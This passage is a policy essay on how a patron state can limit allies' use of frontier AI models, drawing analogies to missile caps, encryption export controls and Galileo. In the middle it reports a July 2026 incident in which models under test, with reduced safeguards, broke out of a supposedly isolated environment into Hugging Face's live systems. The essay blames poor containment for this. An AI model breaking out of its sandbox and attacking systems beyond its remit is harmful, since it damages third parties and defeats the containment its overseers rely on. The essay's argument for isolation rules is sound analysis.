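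The developer's records make that possible. Woodward and Rogoyski apply two terms from the scholars Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman to AI. A state at the centre of a network can shut others out (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). A country that hosts the leading models can do both. The ally has to show a foreign company the weaknesses in its own defences, which gives it a legitimate reason to prefer a model it can run at home.

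Once the ally has downloaded a model, its patron can do little more than ask it to respect limits on the model's use. This is a harder problem than missiles pose, because Ukraine used up its ATACMS within about ten weeks of getting permission to fire them into Russia, while a model file never runs out and costs almost nothing to copy. The US government had the same problem in the 1990s, when it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Unlike encryption, though, AI models need a great deal of hardware. A patron can still count the chips, which are something like a missile's launcher.

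### When attack and defence use the same model

No cap on a model that finds software flaws can allow defence but prevent attack. So, as with a long-range missile, the patron has to either control how the ally uses the model or do the defensive work itself.

The country that has the model could keep it at home, search the ally's software for flaws itself, and send the repairs. This is technically plausible. In a two-year American government competition that ended in August 2025, AI systems found, exploited and repaired flaws in real open-source programs without human help. One repair to a browser or operating system that everyone uses protects every ally at once. This approach would work less well for an ally's military networks, because the ally would have to hand over the code.

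The self-defence floor also rises faster in AI than it did for armies. North Korea's army roughly doubled in the six months before it invaded, fast enough to make the American limit on the South's weapons dangerous. A new model can raise the threat to every badly defended network on the day attackers get it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare a country without access to an underfunded organisation running old systems, which faces stronger attackers and cannot adopt the new defences. They also note that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect, and that good basic security still stops most of them. So an ally below its floor in AI may have easier ways to recover than South Korea had in 1950.

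An AI system can also attack a target that nobody meant it to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, with reduced safeguards and in what it believed was an isolated environment, had broken into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment and reject the idea that the models went rogue. An ally's cyber agency could make the same mistake and let a model break into a foreign government's network. The military caps were meant to restrain governments that might choose to fight, so they would do little to prevent such accidents. Rules on isolating and supervising AI systems would help more, and an ally should find them easier to accept than a cap because they also protect the ally. The United States similarly made its warhead locks more acceptable by fitting them to its own units' weapons.

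### When a company is the supplier

Washington could promise Rhee aid for 720,000 men because it owned or could buy the equipment. It is less able to promise an ally AI, because a licence allows an American developer to serve the ally but does not require it to. The government can therefore refuse access more easily than it can guarantee it. In June 2026, foreign customers usually had no remedy under their contracts because the developer was obeying a legal order.

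An ally therefore has to worry about the company as well as the patron. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that American assurances are less credible because developers also answer to shareholders and creditors. The industry has borrowed heavily against future earnings, and a leading developer might fail or change hands. Problems can arise even when the company is healthy, as when Ukraine had trouble finding out who had slowed its drones.

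The government has since become more involved in the release and sale of frontier models. An executive order in June 2026 set up a standing review of these models before their release, and other leading developers have reportedly let officials approve the customers for their most advanced systems. This makes a limit easier to enforce and should make it clearer who imposed it. It also means that officials, as well as the company, can refuse the ally.

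An ally's consent can also mean less when a company sets the limit. West Germany's government accepted limits in exchange for a place in NATO, and could hold its allies to the bargain. A ministry that accepts a developer's terms of service gets nothing comparable, and the developer can usually change those terms. If the ally's agreement helped the longest military limits last, an AI limit written as a commercial contract lacks one of the main things that sustained them. Governments would have to negotiate the limit directly and include the developers.

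### Galileo, and substitutes that arrive in months

Allies build their own versions of systems they rely on even when nobody has cut off their access. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing GPS in a crisis led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived an old one and China built a new one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

That is probably too simple for Europe, which also wanted the jobs and the technology. But GPS was free and worked well, and the countries paying for Galileo were mostly allies of the United States, so fear of dependence must have been part of the reason. The allies that lost access to two AI models overnight in June 2026 have a stronger motive, because the denial has already happened to them.

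The two cases differ most in how soon a substitute arrived. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, 16 years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. Turkey needed two years for its first 27 landing craft. With AI, the estimates from June put China's leading models three to eight months behind America's best, and anyone can download some of them. If that gap holds, refusing an ally a model for a year denies it a particular ability for eight months at most. After that, the refusal mainly encourages the ally to use a model that leaves Washington without records of its use, though the ally still remains behind any attacker who has the newest model.

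A patron would therefore have to review its limits every few months. The allies changed West Germany's list of forbidden weapons seven times in 26 years, which was often enough for warships. That pace would be too slow for AI, as the EU's cybersecurity agency found when it received access to Mythos 5 late.

Washington eventually accepted Galileo, and in 2004 it agreed with the EU on signals that would let the US jam Galileo's civilian service in a war zone without blocking its own military service. It gave up trying to be the only supplier but kept some influence over how the second system worked. The equivalent for AI would be to help allied developers such as Mistral test and secure their models. That kind of agreement would still be possible if an ally left an American model for a French one, but not if it downloaded Kimi K3.
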